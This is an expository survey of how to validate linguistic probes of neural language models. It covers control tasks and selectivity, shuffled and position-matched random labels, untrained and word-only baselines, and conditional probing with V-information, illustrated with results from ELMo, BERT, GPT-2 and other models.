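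Limiting the number of dimensions effectively raised selectivity. For the linear probe, this means factoring its weight matrix so that all 45 tag scores depend on only 10 combinations of the activation's entries. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked at some settings. Cutting the number of training sentences from 39,832 to 4,000 or 400 raised selectivity for part of speech, because the probe needs fewer examples to learn a general pattern than to memorise a vocabulary. For dependency edges, it lowered accuracy on the real task too much. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help the MLP probes, and stopping training early made little difference for part of speech.

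Selectivity was much lower for dependency edges. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations with a matrix of weights, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for the probe with dropout.) An MLP probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer the more accurate MLP probe when a feature isn't linearly decodable.

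Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear and ten MLP part-of-speech probes. The MLP probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP probes combined a signal for "plural" with a signal for "name" into a feature that ELMo did not represent.

### Comparing layers

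A linear probe for part of speech was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Earlier studies had taken the difference in accuracy as a sign that the first layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest the difference could instead arise because the first layer is closer to the word embeddings, which makes it easier for a probe to use the identity of the word.

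Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control accuracy, which is 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second. The second layer's higher selectivity therefore comes entirely from worse performance on random labels. This supports the claim that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents part of speech any better. Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy simply because word identity is harder to extract from some of them. Hewitt and Liang used the same reasoning to distinguish the second layer from an untrained network whose real-task accuracy was nearly as high.

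In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin, and used it on seven encoders. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, and fell slightly near the end. It was positive at every layer except in Igbo, for which the models had little training text from related languages. Aduah and Meyer interpret the rise as grammatical information accumulating in the middle and later layers. That may be right, but falling control accuracy would also raise selectivity, so any plot of selectivity against depth should include separate curves for part-of-speech accuracy and control accuracy.

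Tokenization can distort the comparison too. Aduah and Meyer assigned random labels to whole words but probed only the first piece of each word. Words that share a first piece can have different random labels, so a probe may do badly on the control task because the first piece's representation doesn't identify the whole word. Selectivity would then be higher for languages whose words the tokenizer splits more often, even if the models represented their grammar no better.

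### Interpreting a selectivity score

Control accuracy measures how well a probe can fit arbitrary labels. A probe that can memorise random labels may still have solved the real task without memorising, by finding the same general pattern as a weaker probe. Selectivity, which is real-task accuracy minus control accuracy, therefore doesn't measure how much of the probe's real-task accuracy comes from the language model.

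Selectivity doesn't measure whether a probe uses context. A lookup table that stores each word's most common tag would score about 90% on part of speech and close to the ceiling on the control task, so its selectivity would be negative. A probe with few dimensions might also reach about 90% by exploiting similarities between the embeddings of words with the same part of speech, but fail on random labels. Its selectivity would then be high, even though it also made its predictions without using context.

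Pimentel et al. (2020) criticise the design on related grounds in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A control task removes ambiguity by giving "love" the same label everywhere, whereas the real task requires the probe to decide whether it is a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label in training and guess the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel et al. see no reason to penalise memorisation, because memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language.

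They also object to Hewitt and Liang's use of the errors on names ending in "s". They argue that a more accurate probe is less likely to mislead overall, so one type of error doesn't justify using a weaker probe. The accuracies here (97.2% and 97.3%) are too close to support either side. The underlying disagreement is about the purpose of probing. A researcher should use the strongest probe available to find out how much information an activation contains. But testing whether the model has arranged the information so that a linear classifier can use it requires knowing what that classifier could have learned without such an arrangement. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies description length to the same control task instead of tuning probes for selectivity.

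A strongly context-dependent feature can have negative selectivity even when the model represents it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models for 12 features. Two had negative selectivity at every stage of pretraining they examined: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its number of steps from the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. The control labels depended only on the word, which a linear probe can identify easily, while the real labels depended on sentence structure, so the negative values mean that the real task was harder than memorising words. For such features, comparing the probe's accuracy with what the word alone predicts is more informative.

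### Features determined by the word

For a context-free feature, the real and control labels are both functions of the word type $v$. For example, the real label $g(v)$ might be "consists only of digits", while the control label $C(v)$ is assigned at random. A probe could memorise either function. Unlike $C$, $g$ gives similar words similar labels, so a probe may be able to learn one rule that covers "42", "1987" and "600".

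Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 types made of digits and 1,000 other types, with ten tokens of each, and that a linear probe receives their embeddings from a model with activations of 4,096 numbers. Every instance of a type has the same embedding, so there are only 2,000 distinct points. A linear probe can give 2,000 points in 4,096 dimensions any labels at all, barring special arrangements. The results might be as follows:

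| How the data is split | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By token, with the same types in both sets | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| By type, with no types in common | 99% | 50% | 49 points |

The embeddings and the real labels are the same in both rows. When the data is split by token, selectivity is zero even though the probe has learned a rule that works for new numbers. With tens of thousands of types, the linear probe could no longer memorise all the random labels, and selectivity would rise even if the digits were no better represented. For a context-free feature, selectivity on shared types measures how much easier the real labels are to learn than arbitrary ones. It also depends on the number of types, the number of dimensions and the amount of training data.

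Holding out word types directly tests whether the probe has learned a pattern shared across types. A control probe would score at chance on the held-out types, because their random labels are unrelated to anything in the training set, so there is no need to train one. *Models In a Spelling Bee* tested spelling this way, splitting the vocabulary into training and test types. The character-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits control tasks for a similar reason, arguing that its probes have no mapping from words to labels to memorise.

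Holding out types for the test requires a feature with enough of them. Llama 2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the feature "consists only of digits" has just ten ordinary positive types in that model. Training a probe on eight of them leaves only two for the test.

The choice of metric also matters when a feature is rare. If 3% of tokens consist only of digits, a control probe that always predicts "no" will be right about 97% of the time. Selectivity measured by accuracy then can't be much more than 3 points, however well the model represents digits. The random labels can also change the control task substantially. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and is randomly labeled "yes", the share of positive control tokens rises from about 3% to 8%. Using a balanced dataset, AUROC and several random draws helps reduce these problems.

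Lexemes and inflections show how much selectivity depends on the regularity of the labels. In its Chinese results, *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports selectivity within 0.003 of zero for linear probes of the lexeme, which a probe mostly has to learn word by word. For inflection in Qwen2.5-7B, selectivity was 0.047 at the embedding layer, 0.387 halfway through the network and 0.408 at the end. The rise with depth could again come from better performance on the real labels, worse performance on the random ones, or both.

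A probe that works on unseen types has found a regularity, but it may not be the labeled feature. Kaushal and Mahowald's control for spelling used random embeddings, which remove every property of the token, including its length. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter and that embeddings contain information about length. A probe for "e" could therefore outperform this control by detecting long tokens.

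A better control preserves the link between labels and properties such as token frequency and length, and randomises the rest. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) did this for categories of tokens taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It sorted tokens into groups with similar frequency, length, embedding size, spacing and character class, then shuffled the labels within each group. The control probe could still use these properties, but not meaning, to predict the labels. With 20 shuffles per category, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the study treats the shuffles as a check for confounding.

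### Other ways to randomise the labels

Each method of randomising labels leaves some information that the control probe can use. A higher score on the real labels than on the randomised ones shows that the real probe uses more than this information.

| Random labels | What the control probe can still use |
|---|---|
| One per word type | The identity of the word |
| One per token, or shuffled across all tokens | Nothing, unless training and test data overlap |
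| Shuffled among similar tokens | Length, frequency and other matched properties |
| One per position in the text | The position |
| Shuffled among tokens at the same position | How common each label is at that position |
| One per sequence of words | The identity of the whole sequence |

**Shuffled labels.** Many recent studies shuffle labels across all examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on a three-way classification of the evidence given to a model. Accuracy across thirteen models ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, almost exactly chance. This shows that the test data were separate from the training data and that the probe's high accuracy did not come from overfitting. As with the split-word probe of Busigin and Pinter, the shuffled-label control can't show which property of the examples the probe used.

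*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from shuffled labels than such a test supports. Its probes predicted whether models' answers to medical questions were correct with an AUROC of 0.710–0.770, while shuffled labels gave an average of 0.488 across all layers. The study concludes that the probe had found a signal of correctness rather than spurious structure, but a probe that detected easy questions would also have fallen to chance when the labels were shuffled. The shuffled scores are more useful as a check on layer selection. When the study took the best layer in each of 16 cases, the shuffled AUROC averaged about 0.557 and reached 0.622, so a modest score at a best layer can be due to chance.

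If control accuracy always stays at chance, subtracting it from task accuracy adds no information. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) drew a separate random label for each token. In one model, the first layer raised accuracy on a group of tasks by 26.71 points and selectivity, the difference between task and control accuracy, by 26.70.

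In a long text, a token's position can predict its label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, dealt with this problem in text where a model reasons step by step before answering. They copied each reasoning token's activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled the token positive if the second run produced the right answer. This happened for 17% of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over 25 tasks. Previous work had found that activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far the reasoning had progressed.

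The experiment had two controls. The first gave all tokens at the same position the same random label. The second shuffled the real labels at each position among the questions, so each position kept its success rate. The table gives the mean AUROC.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

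Shuffling labels within each position is the more relevant control because it preserves the relationship between position and success. That relationship accounts for little of the probes' performance. The probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones in all 50 combinations of task and model, though the smallest gap, on a causal judgement task in Qwen, was only 0.042.

Both controls leave two other explanations open. Some questions may be so easy that copying almost any activation gives the right answer. A probe that detected these questions would beat both controls, even though Mehrafarin and Konstas used different questions for training and testing. Shuffling labels among the tokens of each question would test for this. The probe may also rely on the word itself, since a token that states an intermediate result is probably more useful than "the". A control with one random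 label per word type would show how well these probes can memorise words.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) moved whole sequences of labels from one text to another, which preserves the label frequencies at each position and how labels follow each other. On parity, where the label is whether a running count is odd or even, control accuracy stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 expected from position alone. Probes trained on the real labels were correct at least 99.97% of the time, so position could not explain their accuracy.

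**Labels for sequences of words.** When a feature depends on neighbouring words, a probe might memorise combinations of words. Wang and colleagues probed for how probable a token is after the one or two tokens before it, and gave each pair or triple of tokens a random value as a control. They measured the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Their training and test sets had no pairs or triples in common, so the control probe's predictions for the test set were unrelated to the correct values. If predictions $\hat y$ have the right average but are otherwise independent of the true values $y$, then

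$$R^2 \approx -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

The control score is therefore negative, and subtracting it makes selectivity higher than the real score. The excess reflects how much the control probe's useless predictions vary, so it is better to report the real $R^2$ here.

This control also doesn't show which of the words a probe relies on. The log-probability of a token given the previous two equals its log-probability given only the previous token plus an adjustment for the token before that. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a linear probe predicted the sum with an $R^2$ of 0.764, but the adjustment alone with an $R^2$ of only 0.179. Most of the apparent success on three-word sequences came from information about the last two words. Wang and colleagues found this by probing for the adjustment separately; random labels for triples would not have revealed it.

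Another kind of control uses a real label that the probe should ideally ignore. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied patterns such as ABBA, which can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear probe to recognise six patterns made from one set of words and tested it on patterns made from a different set. As the control, a second probe predicted the last visible word. In Qwen3-8B, the middle layers gave higher accuracy for the pattern and lower accuracy for the word.

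No word appears in both training and test, which is strong evidence against memorised words. The decline in the word probe's accuracy is harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues probed what each layer adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. A middle layer may add little information about the current word while the stream still carries that information from earlier layers, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* found for lexemes. The word probe also used compressed activations and had at most 120 examples per vocabulary, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the pattern probe's.

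Some features, such as named entities, don't fit any of these schemes neatly. A name can span several words, and Aduah and Meyer found no obvious way to extend random word labels to spans. A researcher could give each complete name a random label, but would then have to decide how to treat names that share a word, such as "New York" and "New Zealand".

### How many dimensions the labels need

Probes trained on real and random labels can differ in how many dimensions they need, as well as in accuracy. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, compressed activations from ELMo and BERT to $d$ dimensions with a learned linear map, then trained an MLP probe on the result. They looked for the smallest $d$ that kept accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best they could achieve.

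| Task | ELMo layer 1, real | ELMo layer 1, control | BERT layer 4, real | BERT layer 4, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 5 | 256 | 6 | 128 |
| Type of grammatical relation | 3 | 512 | 5 | 256 |
| Which word a word depends on | 13 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

On ELMo's first layer, accuracy on the part-of-speech task was 93% with the real labels and 88% with the random ones, so the control was learnable, but it needed about 50 times as many dimensions. The larger dimension counts are approximate because, above 32, Hernandez and Andreas tested only powers of two. Random labels need more dimensions because the probe has to distinguish thousands of words, whereas a probe for real parts of speech can ignore most differences between words. Hewitt and Liang had already seen this effect when they limited their probes to 10 dimensions and accuracy fell more on the random labels than on the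 real ones.

Unlike the other controls, the dependency-edge control needed about as few dimensions as the real task. Hernandez and Andreas think this control is too easy because each word follows one of only three rules.

Even without context, real part-of-speech labels needed few dimensions. In BERT's input embeddings they needed 4, while random labels needed 26. These results don't show that a linear classifier would work within those dimensions, because the final probe was non-linear and linear probes did slightly worse. The comparison is also less useful for a yes-or-no feature with a linear probe, which uses a single direction whether the labels are real or random. If the probe can learn both, both need only one dimension.

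### The objection from prompting

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan argue that control accuracy does not measure the probe alone. They replace the separate classifier with a prompt for GPT-2, a 12-layer decoder. The prompt contains the sentence, the word in question and an end marker, and GPT-2 predicts a symbol that stands for a part of speech. Training leaves GPT-2's weights frozen and adjusts only a *prefix* of 200 artificial tokens, whose vectors don't have to match real words.

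They compared this method with logistic regression and an MLP probe, on trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Trained, real | Trained, control | Random weights, real | Random weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

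When the model had random weights, the prompt did little better than always choosing the most common tag (12.58%). Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompt learns very little by itself. Yet selectivity would rank the prompt worst of the three methods on the trained model, at 19.80 points, compared with 24.43 for the MLP probe and 40.81 for logistic regression. They resolve the conflict by rejecting the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can account for success on random labels. If that were true, accuracy on the control task should be the same whatever network the probe is attached to, but it fell sharply for all three methods when the network had random weights.

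The objection that control accuracy depends on the activations is correct. Hewitt and Liang's description implies that the probe has to recognise the word from its activation before it can return the memorised label. The random labels are new to the model, but its activations can already encode the word's identity. Comparing selectivity between models or layers is therefore risky, and the higher selectivity of ELMo's second layer has more than one explanation. The objection is much weaker for comparisons of different probes on the same activations, because word identity is then equally available to each probe.

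Prompting complicates even that comparison, since the prefix changes GPT-2's activations and the prompt repeats the word just before the answer. The 74.48% still matters because the random labels were not in GPT-2, so training the prefix must have stored information about which word goes with which label. Even with one vector of 768 numbers per artificial token, the prefix would have 153,600 trainable numbers, about four times as many as a linear classifier with GPT-2's 768 inputs and the task's 48 labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trainable parameters and that the prefix might learn the real task by itself.

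The results with random weights don't rule out the possibility that the prefix memorises labels. They show that the prefix can't do much without a trained network, but with one, it could use the network's ability to recognise words and memorise their labels. Part of the drop on the random network may also reflect slower learning, since all the methods trained for only one pass through the data.

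## Comparisons with untrained networks and with the word alone

Unlike a control task, which changes only the labels, a baseline comparison keeps the real labels and gives the probe a less informative input. If the probe scores nearly as well on that input, its score on the original activations is weak evidence that it used any information the poorer input lacks.

An *untrained baseline* uses a network of the same design with random weights. It keeps the tokenizer, the text and the size of the vectors, and removes everything the model learned. A *word-only baseline* keeps the word and removes its context. Both still contain a lot of information. A network with random weights gives each word its own vector and mixes neighbouring words into it, and a trained embedding reflects how the word was used throughout the training text. Researchers use several variants:

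| Baseline | What it keeps | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | Word identity | Context, similarities between words |
| Probe on trained embeddings | Word identity, learned similarities | Context, processing by later layers |
| Word run through the model alone | Learned processing of the word | Context |
| Random weights throughout | Word identity, traces of neighbours | Everything learned |
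| Trained embeddings, random layers above | Learned similarities, traces of neighbours | Learned use of context |

### Untrained recurrent networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, showed how well a probe can do on an untrained network. They used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and were standard before transformers. They trained some on language modelling, translation and two other tasks, with 1 to 63 million sentences, and left others with random weights.

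An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units then predicted the part of speech and CCG supertag of each word in the Penn Treebank. A supertag is one of 1,327 labels from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) that describe how a word combines with others. In "she was running the office", for example, the supertag of "running" indicates that it takes an object on its right and a subject on its left.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the better of the two LSTM layers. The trained model is the best bidirectional language model, which combines one LSTM that reads forwards with one that reads backwards.

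| Label | Share of probe data | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With probes trained on all the data, the untrained network scored within about 3 points of the trained one on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags. More than half of the trained network's improvement over the most-frequent-tag rule therefore required no learning in the network.

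An untrained LSTM can do this because each word's vector carries traces of other words. Even with random weights, "love" gets a different vector in "their love of music" than in "they love music". Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe with enough examples memorises which combinations of words go with which tags. Their results support this. With 1% of the training sentences (about 400), part-of-speech accuracy fell by 19 points for the untrained network but only 2 for the trained one, and the untrained network did worse than the most-frequent-tag rule.

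Much of the trained model's 20-point lead came from what it had learned about individual words rather than from context. Trained embeddings place words with similar uses near each other, so a probe can often tag a word that wasn't in its 400 training sentences. With 1% of the data, a probe on the trained model's embeddings reached 89.7%, compared with 79.5% on random embeddings. The layers above the trained embeddings added only about 5 points.

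Untrained networks can also show which patterns come from the architecture. In most of the trained models, the first layer gave better part-of-speech scores than the second. The untrained network had the same pattern (93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second), so the pattern is not by itself evidence that training puts grammar in the lower layer. Reading direction also affected scores. A forward-only language model trained on 63 million sentences reached 84.9% on supertags, slightly less than the untrained network, which read in both directions.

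### What a probe can learn from neighbouring words

To test the memorisation explanation directly, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector, using about 1,000 words of medium frequency as targets. Probes on the untrained networks did this better than probes on any trained model. In both kinds of network, probes identified immediate neighbours better from the first layer and more distant ones better from the second.

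The trained models were better for tagging than the untrained ones, even though nearby words were harder to identify from the trained models' representations. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained models had learned grammatical features. The comparison shows that easier access to neighbouring words can't explain the trained models' lead, but not what they had learned instead.

In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) found that vectors from trained encoders such as BERT and ELMo also contain significant information about the exact words around a token. They argue that a probe might learn standard tasks from this information even if the vectors contain no further linguistic structure. In their view, simple probes and strong baselines help estimate how hard a task is to learn, but can't support conclusions about the kind of structure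 a model represents.

A baseline that includes the neighbouring words would test whether a probe labels "love" a noun, for instance, just because "their" comes before it. A researcher could train one probe on the embeddings of the word and the two words on either side, and another on the activation, then compare their performance. If the activation probe did clearly better, that would rule out the simplest explanation, that it relies only on the word and its neighbours, but the extra information could still concern more distant words rather than grammar.

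Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through an LSTM with random weights. This is a stronger baseline than a fully random network because it removes only the learned use of context. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so judging by accuracy alone, training that layer seemed to add very little.

Selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on the second layer must be using something the model learned. But the gap comes almost entirely from random word labels, which the probe memorised more easily on the untrained network, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between ELMo's two layers. For dependency edges, accuracy alone showed an effect of training. A bilinear probe reached 79.9% on the untrained network, 4.6 points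 below ELMo's second layer and more than 9 below its first.

### Random weights in transformers

The untrained baseline is informative only if its probe has learned as much as it can from the untrained network. In the prompting study of Li and colleagues, an MLP probe on a randomly initialized GPT-2 reached only 47.9% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. This is far below the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag, so the probe evidently had not learned most words' usual tags. A poorly trained probe makes the baseline too low and exaggerates the benefit of training the language model.

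Random networks also differ from each other, so one may not be enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It proposes comparing a trained network with many random ones. If $n$ random networks give probe scores $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and the trained network gives $T$, the p-value is

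$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \ge T}{n+1}.$$

The study used 100 random versions of BERT, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01. For part of speech, with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.

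The sentiment result is less surprising given that the probe received the average vector of a text. An average of random word vectors still contains information about which words occurred, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The study used only 1,000 sentences for this task, so it could also have missed a real difference. According to the study, the part-of-speech result does not show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already linearly available from the token embeddings.

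"Random weights" can also mean several things. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of randomised Pythia model. One was the model before training. The other two had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. The redrawn models were more similar to the trained model than the model before training was, possibly because they preserved the size of the trained weights. A comparison with the original starting weights may therefore partly measure a difference in scale.

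Heap and colleagues used these models to test sparse autoencoders. A language model wrote a description of what each latent responded to, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a check, they gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the descriptions' scores fell almost to chance.

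A consistent vector for each word thus seems to be enough to produce latents that are easy to describe. However, the trained model's latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while the random models' latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This suggests that, for labelled probes, the untrained baseline will be strongest on context-free features, which depend only on the token's identity.

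Some studies train part of the untrained network along with the probe. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) treats the gap between a trained model and a random one as evidence that information emerged in pretraining, rather than only being decodable. The task was to find the parts of a sentence that express who did what to whom. The researchers trained the output layer and token embeddings of both networks on this task and kept the transformer blocks frozen. The random network could therefore adapt its embeddings to the labels, which makes it a harder baseline to beat. The trained network could adapt its embeddings too, so the scores don't describe its original activations. The researchers also ran probes without changing the embeddings, which is closer to ordinary probing.

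### The word without its sentence

The most-frequent-tag rule and a probe on the embedding layer both remove context, but they also remove the later layers' processing of the word itself. That processing matters for features such as the first letter, which never depends on context but became easier to decode after the embedding layer. Running the word through the model by itself removes the rest of the sentence and keeps this processing.

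Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, compared probe accuracy with the verb alone and with the sentence, using BERT and Sheared-Llama, a decoder with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained an MLP probe on vectors from the final layer. For *telicity*, whether a verb describes an action with a natural end point, as in "she built a house", the sentence raised accuracy from 74.8% to 82.9% in BERT and from 75.3% to 82.4% in Sheared-Llama. For whether the verb describes a state or something that unfolds over time, the sentence raised accuracy from 83.0% to 91.7% in BERT and from 83.6% to 90.7% in Sheared-Llama.

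Both features depend on context by definition, but the verb alone was enough for most of the probe's success. Reporting only the 82.9% would greatly overstate how much context contributes. The comparison is imperfect because a model rarely receives a single word as its whole input and may process it unusually. If so, the word-only score is too low, and context contributes even less than the comparison suggests.

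Feng and colleagues also returned to the five-word sentences of Klafka and Ettinger, who had reported only non-linear probes, and found that linear probes worked too. On Sheared-Llama, a logistic regression on the verb's activation predicted whether the subject was animate with 99.9% accuracy. As a control, they ran each word through the model alone and gave its final-layer vector to the MLP probe. Accuracy was 100% for the subject and close to 50% for every other word, so the information about the subject in the verb's vector must have come from the sentence. The 100% accuracy for the subject is weak evidence about the model, since the probe could have memorised the dataset's nouns.

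### Conditional probing

The usual way to use a baseline is to train one probe on the activation $h$ and another on a baseline vector $B$, such as the word's embedding, then subtract the scores:

$$\text{Perf}(h) - \text{Perf}(B).$$

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call this *baselined probing* and point out a flaw. The activation loses credit for anything it has discarded, even if it has gained something the embedding never contained. Their alternative, *conditional probing*, gives both probes the baseline:

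$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

Here $[B; h]$ is the two vectors joined end to end. The zeros in the second term only keep the inputs the same length. Because the first probe already receives the embedding, the activation can improve the score only by adding information the embedding lacks, or by putting information the embedding already contains into a form the probe can use more easily.

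Hewitt and colleagues base the method on *V-information*, a measure of how much a particular kind of probe can learn from a vector. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The *V-entropy* of the label $Y$ given a vector $R$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right],$$

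where $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. V-information is the reduction in V-entropy that comes from seeing the vector, and its conditional form is the reduction that comes from seeing $h$ when the probe already has $B$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R),$$

$$\text{conditional } I_{\mathcal V} = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid [B; 0]) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid [B; h]).$$

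If $\mathcal{V}$ contained every possible function, V-information would equal ordinary mutual information. When $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, a network can increase V-information by putting the same facts into a form that the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can use more easily. Conditional probing estimates conditional V-information when performance is measured as the negative of the average loss.

**A worked example.** Suppose that every token is a noun or a verb, and that the two are equally common. Half the tokens belong to words that are usually nouns and half to words that are usually verbs, and each word takes its unusual tag 10% of the time. The embedding is a single number, $B = 1$ for words that are usually nouns and $B = -1$ for words that are usually verbs. The activation encodes only the exceptions: $h = 1$ for an unexpected noun, $h = -1$ for an unexpected verb and $h = 0$ otherwise.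 The best linear probes would then do as follows:

| Input | Accuracy | V-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 |
| $B$ | 90% | 0.47 |
| $h$ | 55% | 0.90 |
| $B$ and $h$ | 100% | 0 |

A probe on $h$ alone classifies the exceptions correctly but is at chance on the other 90% of tokens, so its accuracy is 55%. Baselined probing therefore gives $55 - 90 = -35$ points, which suggests the activation is nearly useless. Conditional probing gives $100 - 90 = 10$ points, or 0.47 bits, which is all the information the embedding lacked. The combined probe can compute $B + 2h$ and predict "noun" when the result is positive.

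The result depends on how the activation encodes the exceptions. Suppose $h$ were only a flag, 1 for any unexpected tag and 0 otherwise. The two inputs together would still determine every label, but the probe would have to reverse the usual tag whenever the flag was 1. A linear probe can add inputs but can't use one to reverse the meaning of another. Trained in the usual way, it would gain nothing from the flag, so the conditional V-information would be zero for linear probes. An MLP probe could recover the full 0.47 bits. A result of zero therefore means that the chosen family of probes can't use the activation to improve on the baseline.

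**ELMo and RoBERTa.** Hewitt and colleagues applied the method with linear probes, using the embedding layer as the baseline. The table gives their results for ELMo in bits.

| Feature | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
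| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

These results help answer the question about ELMo's two layers that selectivity left open. For part of speech, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01 or 0.02 when both probes also receive the embedding. Most of that lead came from the first layer retaining more information about the word, and the two layers add nearly the same amount of information beyond it. For grammatical relations, the first layer keeps most of its lead.

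The difference between the two measures is informative in itself. Subtracting the baselined value from the conditional one leaves

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid [B; h]),$$

which is what the embedding would add to a probe that already had the activation. This is the information that the layer has lost or made harder to use. For the 17-tag part of speech, it is 0.02 bits in the first layer and 0.04 in the second. In theory it can't be negative, because a probe could ignore the embedding. For sentiment in the first layer it comes out at −0.01, which gives an idea of the rounding and estimation error. Differences of 0.01 bits elsewhere in the table therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

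In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer encoder, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that this decline mainly affected information already in the embeddings, while the rest persisted much deeper. Conditioning on the embeddings also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

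For a context-free feature such as "contains a digit", a linear probe may already predict every label correctly from the embedding. The conditional score is then zero in every layer, however well the model represents the feature, so conditional probing is unsuitable for studying it.

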